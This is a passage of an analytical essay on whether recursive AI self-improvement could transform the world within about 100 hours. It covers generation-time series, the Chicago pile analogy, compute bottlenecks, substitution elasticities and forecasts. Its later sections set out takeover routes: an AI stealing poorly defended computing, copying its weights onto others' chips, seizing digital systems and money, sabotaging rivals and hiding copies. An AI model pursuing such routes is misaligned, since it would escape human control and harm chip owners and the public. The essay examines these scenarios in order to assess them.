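Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, suggested in 1985 how generation times might shrink. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI systems take over the research behind this doubling. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months

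At the end of any generation, the time left equals the length of the generation that has just finished.

| Generation | Length, and time left afterwards | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 2 |
| 2 | 12 months | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 16 |
| 6 | 23 days | 64 |
| 8 | 137 hours | 256 |
| 9 | 68 hours | 512 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 1,024 |

A generation lasting exactly 50 hours would begin 100 hours before the end. The last 100 hours therefore include part of the ninth generation and all of the tenth and later ones, each of which lasts less than about 50 hours. Nearly all the growth happens in this period, because infinitely many doublings are still to come.

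But the transition would hardly be a surprise. When the last 100 hours begin, computers are already 256 times as fast as at the start, and researchers have been working at double speed or more for two years. A year before the end, anyone counting the doublings could have noticed that the second took half as long as the first. There would be much more warning if each generation were only 10 per cent shorter than the one before, because a series that starts with 24 months would then take 20 years.

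However, the early generations may not reveal which series we are in. Suppose the nth generation takes 24/n months, so the first five take 24, 12, 8, 6 and 4.8 months. The sum of this series has no limit, so it has no final date, and generations take almost 13 years to shrink to 50 hours. Yet it matches Solomonoff's series for the first three years, so people could see the acceleration and still be badly wrong about how long they had. Ord concludes from cases like this that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote unless we already know the form of the equation.

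Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* that a self-improving AI should either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for an extremely rapid rise. He thought it would improve at a pace people could comfortably follow only under exactly the right law of diminishing returns. A commenter objected that without a numerical prediction, he couldn't say that the rise might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales cover a narrow range, and that an AI would most likely be far slower or far faster. The commenter answered that the AI would start inside that range, because people would do the early work, possibly for many years, and would keep building its parts for some time afterward.

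I think the commenter is right about the start. If a process begins with human researchers and speeds up step by step, its steps will take years, then months, then weeks before they take hours. If the first generation took 50 hours and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole series would finish within 100 hours, but we would still need to explain why it didn't start earlier and more slowly. A hard takeoff "without obvious precursors" therefore needs a threshold as well as feedback. The loop can't run until some condition holds, and it must run fast as soon as that condition is met.

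The Chicago pile took years of fission research, but its chain reaction had a generation time of a tenth of a second as soon as k passed 1. An AI design might similarly be useless for research until one last setting was right, and then immediately work at a computer's speed.

But even the pile gave people with instruments plenty of warning. A few uranium atoms are always splitting on their own, and below the threshold each neutron they release starts a chain that dies out. The whole chain, including the first neutron, averages 1/(1 − k) neutrons. That comes to 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and about 1,700 when it is 0.9994, so the radiation rose steeply as the group added layers. Smyth describes how they left an indium foil near the centre every night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. They used the results to plot a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical size,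 and could extend the line to predict which layer would bring the pile to that size. They reached it at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required.

People would get a similar warning from AI if its k rose gradually. At a k of 0.5, further improvements would double the total gain from each one people made, and at 0.9 they would multiply it by ten. Research would therefore speed up dramatically before it could continue without people. The warning would be absent only if a single experiment took k from a low value to well above 1. Because the factors discussed earlier multiply, fixing one bad setting could do that if the setting had made the whole system useless for research.

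Vinge's avalanche analogy suggests that the force of such an event would come from what had built up beforehand. Snow builds up over weeks, and one skier can then release all of it, so the size of the avalanche depends on the amount of snow and hardly at all on the skier. In AI, the snow would be the hardware overhang that Yudkowsky described. The analogy also makes sense of Vinge's apparently contradictory remarks about precursors, because people can often tell that a slope is dangerous without knowing which day it will give way. It doesn't show whether AI researchers would recognize the danger.

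### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear explosion draws on fuel that is already there and all of the same kind. The fuel of an intelligence explosion is less clear. Good ideas, training data, chips and electricity are all candidates, and a shortage of any one could stop the process. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks and gaps in the available data. A flaw in the first system could also stall the rise much earlier. He warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it produced a perfect reasoner.

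*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers people who find such limits reassuring by pointing out that a bullet also has a maximum speed but still goes through skin. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a limit makes AI safe. But a takeoff within hours also requires the fuel to be within the system's reach when it starts, because new chips, power stations and experimental results would take longer than hours to obtain.

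Hanson's favourite test case suggests that the insights needed to fuel an explosion can also be thinly spread. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he describes Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones, and so on. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thinks the team's output didn't feed back strongly enough into its own abilities. A mouse doesn't make its inventor smarter, but an AI might improve its own ability to invent. Engelbart's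 failure is therefore better evidence about groups of people with good tools than about machines that can redesign themselves.

Returns on research can also diminish because the easy improvements tend to come first, whereas each brick added to a pile of fresh uranium is much like the last. Yudkowsky gives an extreme version of the argument for a fizzle, in which the gain grows only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that spent a million units of thought on improving itself would gain about 14 units. Reinvesting those 14 units would increase the gain by only about 0.001% of a unit. He doesn't believe that returns are this poor, but the example shows that a feedback loop can be complete and still achieve almost nothing.

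In one respect, the comparison makes AI seem too easy to control. Uranium can't remove the control rods that slow its chain reaction, but Yudkowsky points out that a capable AI might look for ways around whatever limited its growth, for example by stealing poorly defended computing power. The limits at the start of a takeoff might therefore not hold an hour later.

The hardest problem is that intelligence has no agreed unit, whereas physicists can count neutrons. For example, if a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about a third every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, so whether p is 0 or 1 depends on the choice of scale. Similarly, "k = 1.1" has no definite meaning for AI unless we define what makes one improvement 1.1 times as large as the last.

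Ord shows that if two measures are related so that each grows without limit whenever the other does, then either both have a vertical asymptote or neither has. This applies to a measure and its logarithm, but not to every sensible pair of measures. Suppose a system gets 96 per cent of tasks right one year, then 97, 98, 99 and finally 100. The average number of tasks per mistake goes from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. Someone who plotted only tasks per mistake would see an explosion, although the system had improved by one percentage point a year and could do nothing beyond that set of tasks. Ord has the same doubt about the time horizon, a popular measure from the research organisation METR based on the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. It could become infinite for the tasks in the test while the system still lacked important human abilities.

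Two researchers who disagree completely about what intelligence is could still agree on how many days passed between starting work on one AI system and using it to build the next. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report this generation time, especially for the initial training on large amounts of data and the later training by trial and error, which are the two slowest parts of training a new model.

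## Could AI research make that much progress in hours?

AI research would have to go about 876 times as fast as it does now to fit ten years of progress into Vinge's 100 hours, since ten years contain about 87,600 hours. Nobody knows how much progress separates human-level AI from something far beyond it, and ten years is only a convenient guess. Even one year's worth would require research to go about 88 times as fast, and thirty years' worth would require more than 2,600 times.

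Researchers often measure progress by effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Developers can double it by using twice as much computation, or by finding a method that needs half as much for the same result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts its growth at over tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold counting improvements developers make after a model's main training. Effective training compute rose by a factor of 100,000 to a million between GPT-2, which wrote grammatical sentences with little meaning, and GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated questions about science, law and history. That jump took about four years, so research would have to go about 350 times as fast to make one of the same size in 100 hours.

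### Which steps can faster thinking shorten?

A typical training run for a leading model takes three months, or about 2,190 hours. A single run would take 22 times as long as Vinge allows for the whole transition, even if AI systems did all the planning and programming instantly.

| Step | What faster thinking can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | shorten it almost without limit | very little |
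| Writing the code | shorten it almost without limit | running the code to test it |
| Running an experiment | design a smaller one, or stop it early | the computation |
| Training a new leading model | find a method that needs less computation | the computation |
| Evaluating the new model | write better tests | the model's own work on the tests |

Suppose AI makes all the thinking instantaneous but leaves the waiting as it is. If waiting takes up a tenth of research time now, research can go at most ten times as fast. If it takes up a hundredth, the limit is 100 times. For a speed-up of 876, waiting can take up only about 0.11 per cent of the time, or ten hours a year, which is roughly the length of one overnight experiment.

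More researchers would not remove this limit. If a company ran 100,000 copies of a human-level system for 100 hours, the copies would do over 1,100 years of thinking in total. But they would all be waiting for the same experiments, and if the company's chips were already busy, they couldn't get the results sooner by running more experiments in parallel.

The same arithmetic applies to any work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In this model, better technology yields more AI research per unit of computing and shrinks the share of tasks that people still have to do. Greater efficiency alone produces more copies of the same AI researcher, all unable to do the same tasks. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing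 for training and experiments, so even a result in which an explosion occurs would not show that one could happen on existing chips.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about speed. They argue that AI research could accelerate itself without more chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. They acknowledge that training from scratch takes months and that experiments can require a lot of computing power, but they find possible workarounds for both. One of these, described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is for each system to speed up the training of the next. If training times halved with each generation, as in Solomonoff's series, a three-month run would shrink to under nine hours by the ninth generation, but the first eight would take six months.

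### When would hours be enough?

Training runs last for months partly because companies choose to make them that large. A company with a better method could train an equally good model in less time, although it would usually prefer to use the same time to train a better one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that matches GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text. The same speedup would shorten a three-month run to about three hours, but it took researchers seven years to achieve.

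A takeoff within hours would therefore be much easier to imagine if the new method needed very little computation to learn from the start. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take nearly six days (more than 100 hours) to do the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4. A brain-like method of the kind Byrnes expects, needing less than a thousandth as many operations, would take at most about eight minutes if the work could be divided perfectly among the chips. It probably couldn't be, because each step of training depends on the steps before it, but the calculation shows how much training time depends on the method.

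The system could also improve without training a successor. It might rewrite the software around it, find better ways to use its tools, or keep learning while it works. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI system designed mainly to improve its own test scores might discover this kind of continual learning. That matters for Vinge's timescale because the system would not have to wait three months for a training run.

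Quick improvements of this kind often have low ceilings, though. If a program already uses its chip at 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. An improvement to one part of a process also matters less as that part gets cheaper. Suppose training needs two procedures that cost $1 million each, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total falls from $2 million to $1,001,000, so efficiency has not quite doubled. A further thousandfold improvement to the same procedure would save less than $1,000. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while until the part that AI can't improve holds it back.

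Even if learning took few resources and required no retraining, the system would still need enough computers to do the work of more than one moderately clever researcher. That is why people who expect a very fast takeoff usually assume a hardware overhang, in which those computers are already available.

### Is there a large hardware overhang?

With an overhang, researchers who found a better method could use it on existing chips without waiting for new factories. If the method were 1,000 times as efficient as the old one, a cluster that used to support 1,000 AI researchers could support a million.

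When Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such an overhang existed, AI researchers used only a tiny part of the world's computing power. Companies have since used much of that spare capacity. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At 4.5-fold a year, it would have grown more than a billionfold by 2024. It has also grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI computing power, so the largest training runs now use a far greater share of that supply.

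The laboratories also keep their chips in use between training runs, so if a new AI researcher needs chips, someone else in the company has to give them up. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, and 90 per cent into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

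This is a good objection to the idea of a large unused reserve, but it doesn't rule out an overhang. Chips can be busy all day running an inefficient method. A company that found a much better one could stop its old experiments within minutes and give the new system all its chips. The size of the overhang depends on the gap between the present method and the best one that could run on the same chips, and nobody knows how large that gap is.

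To estimate this distance for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) interviewed people about how AI software might become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains could be, then had others review the results. In the comments, one of them agreed that their range was too narrow and that a wider one would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The same uncertainty also allows for very small explosions, so it leaves Vinge's scenario possible but doesn't otherwise support it.

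A large overhang also helps only a group that has access to the hardware. A small laboratory with an extraordinary method would have to rent, buy or steal most of its computing, while a large company could give the system 100,000 chips at once. The companies best placed to exploit an overhang are therefore the ones already using their chips most heavily.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

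Most of the argument about speed is about whether AI researchers would run out of computing power before they ran out of ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives the sceptic's case in its simplest form. Researchers have to test ideas to learn which ones work, and testing takes computing power. Better researchers can waste less of it, but once their experiments are as efficient as possible, they can't go any faster. Later ideas are also harder to find and may take more experiments, so progress would eventually slow down.

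Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is the amount of computing, L is the amount of research labour, and α is the weight given to computing, which Forethought sets at a half. ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing. If ρ is below zero, the pace of progress has a ceiling that even infinitely many perfect researchers could not exceed without more chips. Economists also express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 whenever there is a ceiling.

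In the next table, today's computing, labour and pace of progress are all set at 1. The last column shows how much research labour, by the formula, would produce an 876-fold speed-up on today's chips.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up | Labour needed for a speed-up of 876 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | no amount is enough |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | no amount is enough |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | no amount is enough |
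| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | about 10^18 times as much |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | about a million | 27 million times as much |
| 0 | 1 | no maximum | 770,000 times as much |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | no maximum | 2,700 times as much |

Studies of other industries have found values of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to somewhere between 2 and 100 times. Even a 100-fold speed-up would be too small to fit ten years of progress into 100 hours. Epoch AI used one of these studies, which put σ at 0.7 for American manufacturing, to argue that a software-driven explosion would end before it had made AI even ten times as efficient.

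Forethought gives several reasons for not applying these figures to AI. The studies usually compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They measure what happens when a factory gets more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. AI researchers can also test ideas on models a thousandth of the usual size, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent.

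These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, and they make a ceiling of 2 or 6 hard to believe, but they don't establish the right figure. Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. His judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. A speed-up of 876 is possible only if ρ is above about −0.102, so Vinge's timescale requires ρ to be in roughly the upper half of this already optimistic range.

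Within that range, the choice of ρ makes little difference at first. A laboratory with 1,000 times as much research labour would progress about 10 times as fast if ρ were −0.2 and about 32 times as fast if it were 0. In 100 hours, it would make between six weeks and four and a half months of ordinary progress. It could be far ahead of its competitors within a year, but it would not make ten years of progress in a week.

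Davidson also replies that labour can replace capital more easily in estimates over long periods than over short ones, perhaps because firms redesign their work around whatever is plentiful. He suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could make such changes in days or weeks instead of decades. That would hardly delay an explosion that took a year, but it could easily take all of Vinge's 100 hours.

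He also mentions an extreme case in which AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so they don't need to run the experiment at all. This shows that a strict ceiling can't be right for infinite amounts of labour. It isn't a practical way around the ceiling, though, because the AI researchers would themselves run on chips and would need far more computation than the experiment they were imitating.

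### Have laboratories replaced computing with people so far?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers during this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have used much more computing per employee as a result.

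In the simplest version of the model, the estimate of σ is 2.58, so when researchers become twice as expensive relative to computing, a company uses about six times as much computing per researcher. By this estimate, research labour could replace computing rather easily, and there would be no ceiling.

A second version assumes that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment costs more, even though computation gets cheaper. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers could not speed up progress without extra experiments.

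If σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible as long as more researchers produce new ideas faster than ideas become harder to find. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if improvements make further improvements so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would already produce one. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Both rest on 27 observations, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from people in sales or operations. The authors had no reliable history of how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. In the second estimate, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, although the aim was to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that this estimate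 in particular could be badly wrong.

The one-third assumption comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for the same company and year suggest that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but the ratios differ by a factor of 27. If the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, the error would not affect the estimates of σ. If it changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong.

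Past algorithmic progress is some evidence against the second version. Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over ten years, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips. If those experiments were essential, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and they didn't. But companies also hired many more researchers during those years, which could have hidden part of the effect of having fewer experiments.

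*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, shows how much even a moderate dependence on computing would matter. They use growth figures from AI laboratories to estimate the returns to research, meaning how fast efficiency improves compared with how fast the inputs to research grow. In their figures, efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year, which means that it tripled. Computing grew at a rate of 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Giving computing a weight of two thirds,

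returns = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

An explosion needs returns above 1, so this figure would fall just short if AI could supply more of every input. But AI can supply only more labour, not more chips, and labour has a third of the weight, so the effective figure is about 0.3. Giving labour that weight also raises the amount of it needed for a speed-up of 876 when ρ is 0, from 770,000 times today's level to about 670 million times.

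Part of the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, identifies this as a crux. If the most important improvements show up only in very large models, AI researchers can't find them through millions of tiny experiments. Karpathy's agent improved a small model in ways that carried over to a larger one, but these were refinements to a method that already worked.

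Gains from better algorithms seem to depend on scale. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms improved efficiency by about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. In the most extreme interpretation, better algorithms help only when there is more computing to use them on, so progress would stop soon after the supply of new chips did. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that laboratories expected their models to keep growing, so they looked for methods that worked well at large scale and had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different methods.

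A rough estimate of the computing needed makes the problem with Vinge's timescale clearer. The world's AI computing is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If it grew at that rate for the past ten years, today's chips could redo all of that decade's computing in about ten months. To repeat the decade's experiments in 100 hours, they would have to run 73 times as fast. But if the growth continued for another ten years, the world would use as much computing in that time as today's chips could do in about 128,000 years, which is 11 million times what they can do in 100 hours.

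To make the next ten years' progress in 100 hours, an AI system would have to learn as much as researchers would have learned with vastly more computing, even though much of the world's computing goes into serving customers rather than research. The system would not have to repeat every experiment people would have run, and better experimental design could plausibly reduce the computing needed by a factor of ten or a hundred. Reducing it by a factor of a million would require something closer to a new theory that could predict most results without running the experiments.

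Laboratories could replace some of this speculation with evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both staff and computing between teams. If teams with a tenth of the usual computing made nearly as much progress, a software-driven explosion would look much more likely. Such experiments would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI instead of human labour, or at least asking research managers what they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

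### Does AI research sustain itself yet?

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research work for people to begin measuring how much they sped up AI research. In a survey for one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's researchers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

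None of this shows that AI progress itself went four or eight times as fast. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. On tests of AI research ability, recent models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours to improve a well-defined program, but they have low success rates on complex debugging.

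Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to ask whether progress could accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They put the returns to research at 1, because they assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Tripling a model's effective compute raises its score by about 7 points, which makes the last term about 6.5. The remaining term must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

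The actual figure seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported is right, productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

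In terms of the Chicago pile, k would be about 0.56, and if nothing else changed, the feedback would eventually speed up progress by a factor of about 2.3. With METR's lower survey figures instead of Anthropic's, k would be about 0.14 to 0.28.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and it is sensitive to at least one number they had to choose. They used a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. If only that number changed, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 7, so the 9 per cent estimate would be high enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. On the other hand, the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research inputs have probably grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues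 assumed since OpenAI and others began running so many coding agents.

The loop was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but nobody could measure it well enough to be sure. The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest point.

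Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a takeoff within hours, because the speed would still depend on the generation time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work needs. AI might get much better at problems whose answers it can check itself, such as programming and mathematics, while improving more slowly at everything else. Progress would then accelerate on some tests without a takeoff to superintelligence.

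### How long do forecasters expect a takeoff to last?

Davidson and Houlden give the most relevant forecast. They think that once AI has fully automated AI research, better software alone has about a 60 per cent chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time. They measure a year of progress at recent rates, which reflect both additional chips and better software.

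In his note on computing bottlenecks, Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. At recent rates of ten- to thirtyfold a year, that increase would take about three and a half to five years.

Other forecasts use different measures. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast covers when AI could build its successors without people, but not how long a takeoff would then last. In the AI Futures Project's *AI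 2027* scenario, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence, which Josephson summarizes as taking just a few years.

| Forecast | Outcome | Probability | Speed-up over recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | over 3 years of progress in under a year | about 60% | over 3 |
| Davidson and Houlden | over 10 years of progress in under a year | about 20% | over 10 |
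| Forethought | effective compute up 100,000-fold in under a year | 10–40% | at least 3.4 to 5 |
| METR's experts | effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029 | 20% | 3 |
| METR's superforecasters | the same | 8% | 3 |
| *AI 2027* | superintelligence through self-improvement in a few years | a scenario | not comparable |
| Vinge's timescale | 10 years of progress in 100 hours | none stated | 876 |

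None of these figures is the probability of a takeoff within hours. But Davidson and Houlden's second estimate limits the probability of one version, ten years of progress in 100 hours, because that would also be ten years of progress in less than a year. If their estimate is right, the chance that software alone would produce such a takeoff after full automation is less than 20 per cent. How much less depends on how likely progress is to become 876 times faster once it has become 10 times faster, which they don't estimate.

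## Could the world itself be transformed in hours?

Suppose a laboratory has a system far beyond human ability at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Vinge's 100 hours would end at 1 p.m. that Friday. Giving the system all of that time to change the world is generous, because in his scenario the rise in capability must also happen within the 100 hours.

What the system could achieve by Friday depends on what counts as transforming the world. Four grades of change run into quite different limits:

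- copies of the system running on many of the world's existing computers
- control of digital systems and money
- a lead that nobody else can reverse
- visible change in the physical world

### Copies on existing computers

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect that people will be able to run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as they have trained it. The developer would already have chips, fast connections and permission to use them, so filling its own data centres with copies would be close to routine.

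Spreading to other people's computers is harder, partly because a large model is much bigger than a worm like Slammer. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so a copy takes up a terabyte. If every copy sends out another as soon as it arrives, 20 doublings turn one copy into about a million.

| Connection | Time to send one copy | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 19 days |
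| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 27 minutes |

The model also has to fit into the fast memory of the chips that run it. At 80 gigabytes per chip, a one-terabyte model needs 13 chips, or perhaps 16 to leave some memory free for computation. If the world had, for illustration, 20 million suitable chips, they could hold 1.25 million copies. Most such chips are in large data centres with fast connections, so bandwidth alone might delay the system by only a few hours.

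But even by taking them all, a laboratory that started with 100,000 chips could increase its computing at most 200-fold, which is fewer than eight doublings. Any further increase would have to come from chip factories or better software.

The owners would also notice, because a system that took over most of their chips would interrupt services that paying customers were using. Slammer needed about ten minutes without interference, whereas a large model would have to keep its chips for days while their owners could cut the network connection or the power. A system that took only 1 per cent of the chips might stay hidden for longer, but those chips would only triple the laboratory's computing. Renting the chips, or persuading their owners to hand them over, might work better than taking them.

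### Control of digital systems and money

AI systems can be good at breaking into computers without being superhuman. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because of the hacking abilities of such models. A far more capable system could plausibly disrupt banks, communications and power supplies in many countries within hours.

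Controlling a system is harder than disrupting it because control has to be maintained. An attacker who wants to run a payment network, rather than crash it once, must keep its operators from restoring the previous day's records or shutting it down. The defenders would probably have strong AI systems too, unless the breakthrough had produced a system far more capable than every earlier one.

Money is useful only while other people honour it, and banks and courts can reverse a transfer they think is fraudulent. Many markets also close overnight and at weekends. If the 100 hours began when the New York Stock Exchange closed on a Friday, they would include only 13 hours of its normal trading. Some markets never close, and a system could make a fortune quickly, but the money would be of little use that week if sellers needed a year to deliver what it ordered.

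### A lead that nobody can reverse

If production keeps doubling, a head start multiplies the leader's production, relative to a follower's, by 2 raised to the power (head start ÷ doubling time). Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate, a two-year lead means four times the production, and a 100-hour lead means less than 1 per cent more. A 100-hour lead would mean about 20 per cent more if output doubled every 16 days, and 18 times as much if it doubled every day.

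A lead gained in a few days would therefore have to depend on something other than production. The leading system might sabotage its rivals, or hide copies of itself so well that nobody could remove them all. People might also hand it the lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession", and a frightened government could give an AI system authority over its armed forces in an afternoon.

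The system would still depend on people to keep the power stations running and replace broken chips. Its lead could therefore become irreversible within 100 hours only if people couldn't cut off the system's supplies, wouldn't because they had come to rely on it, or didn't realize that they should.

The decisive change could take place within hours even if its visible effects took years, and nobody could be sure on Friday whether it had happened. Similarly, a chess player can be in a lost position twenty moves before checkmate without knowing it.

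### The arithmetic of physical change

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, or roughly 180 every 100 hours. It also estimates that a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that make a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, would currently cap production at about 500,000 a year. At that rate, factories would still make only about 5,700 robots in 100 hours.

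A system could do visible damage with the machines that already exist, for example by stopping them. To build on a large scale within days, it would need machinery that makes more of itself. If a mass M₀ doubles every T hours, then after t hours it has grown to

M = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

Growing from one kilogram to a billion tonnes (10¹² kilograms) takes about 40 doublings. To fit them into 100 hours, each can take only 2.5 hours. Starting with a thousand tonnes of machinery helps surprisingly little, because 20 doublings would remain and each could take only five hours.

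Some living things reproduce fast enough. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, gives the fastest bacteria a generation time of 15 to 20 minutes, and Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* says the fastest algae double every couple of hours. Forethought uses fruit flies and rats as examples of replicators with brains. By a naive calculation, two fruit flies could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Rats take about six weeks to double.

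| What is copying itself | Doubling time | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal molecular replicator (Freitas's estimate) | 100 seconds | 1.1 hours |
| Molecular factory (Drexler's estimate) | 1,000 seconds | 11 hours |
| Fastest bacteria | 15–20 minutes | 10–13 hours |
| Fastest algae | about 2 hours | 80 hours |
| **Vinge's timescale** | **2.5 hours** | **100 hours** |
| Fruit flies | 1.2 days | 48 days |
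| Fast-built solar power system | 10 days to a month | 1.1–3.3 years |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 4.6 years |
| Automated factories | about a year | 40 years |

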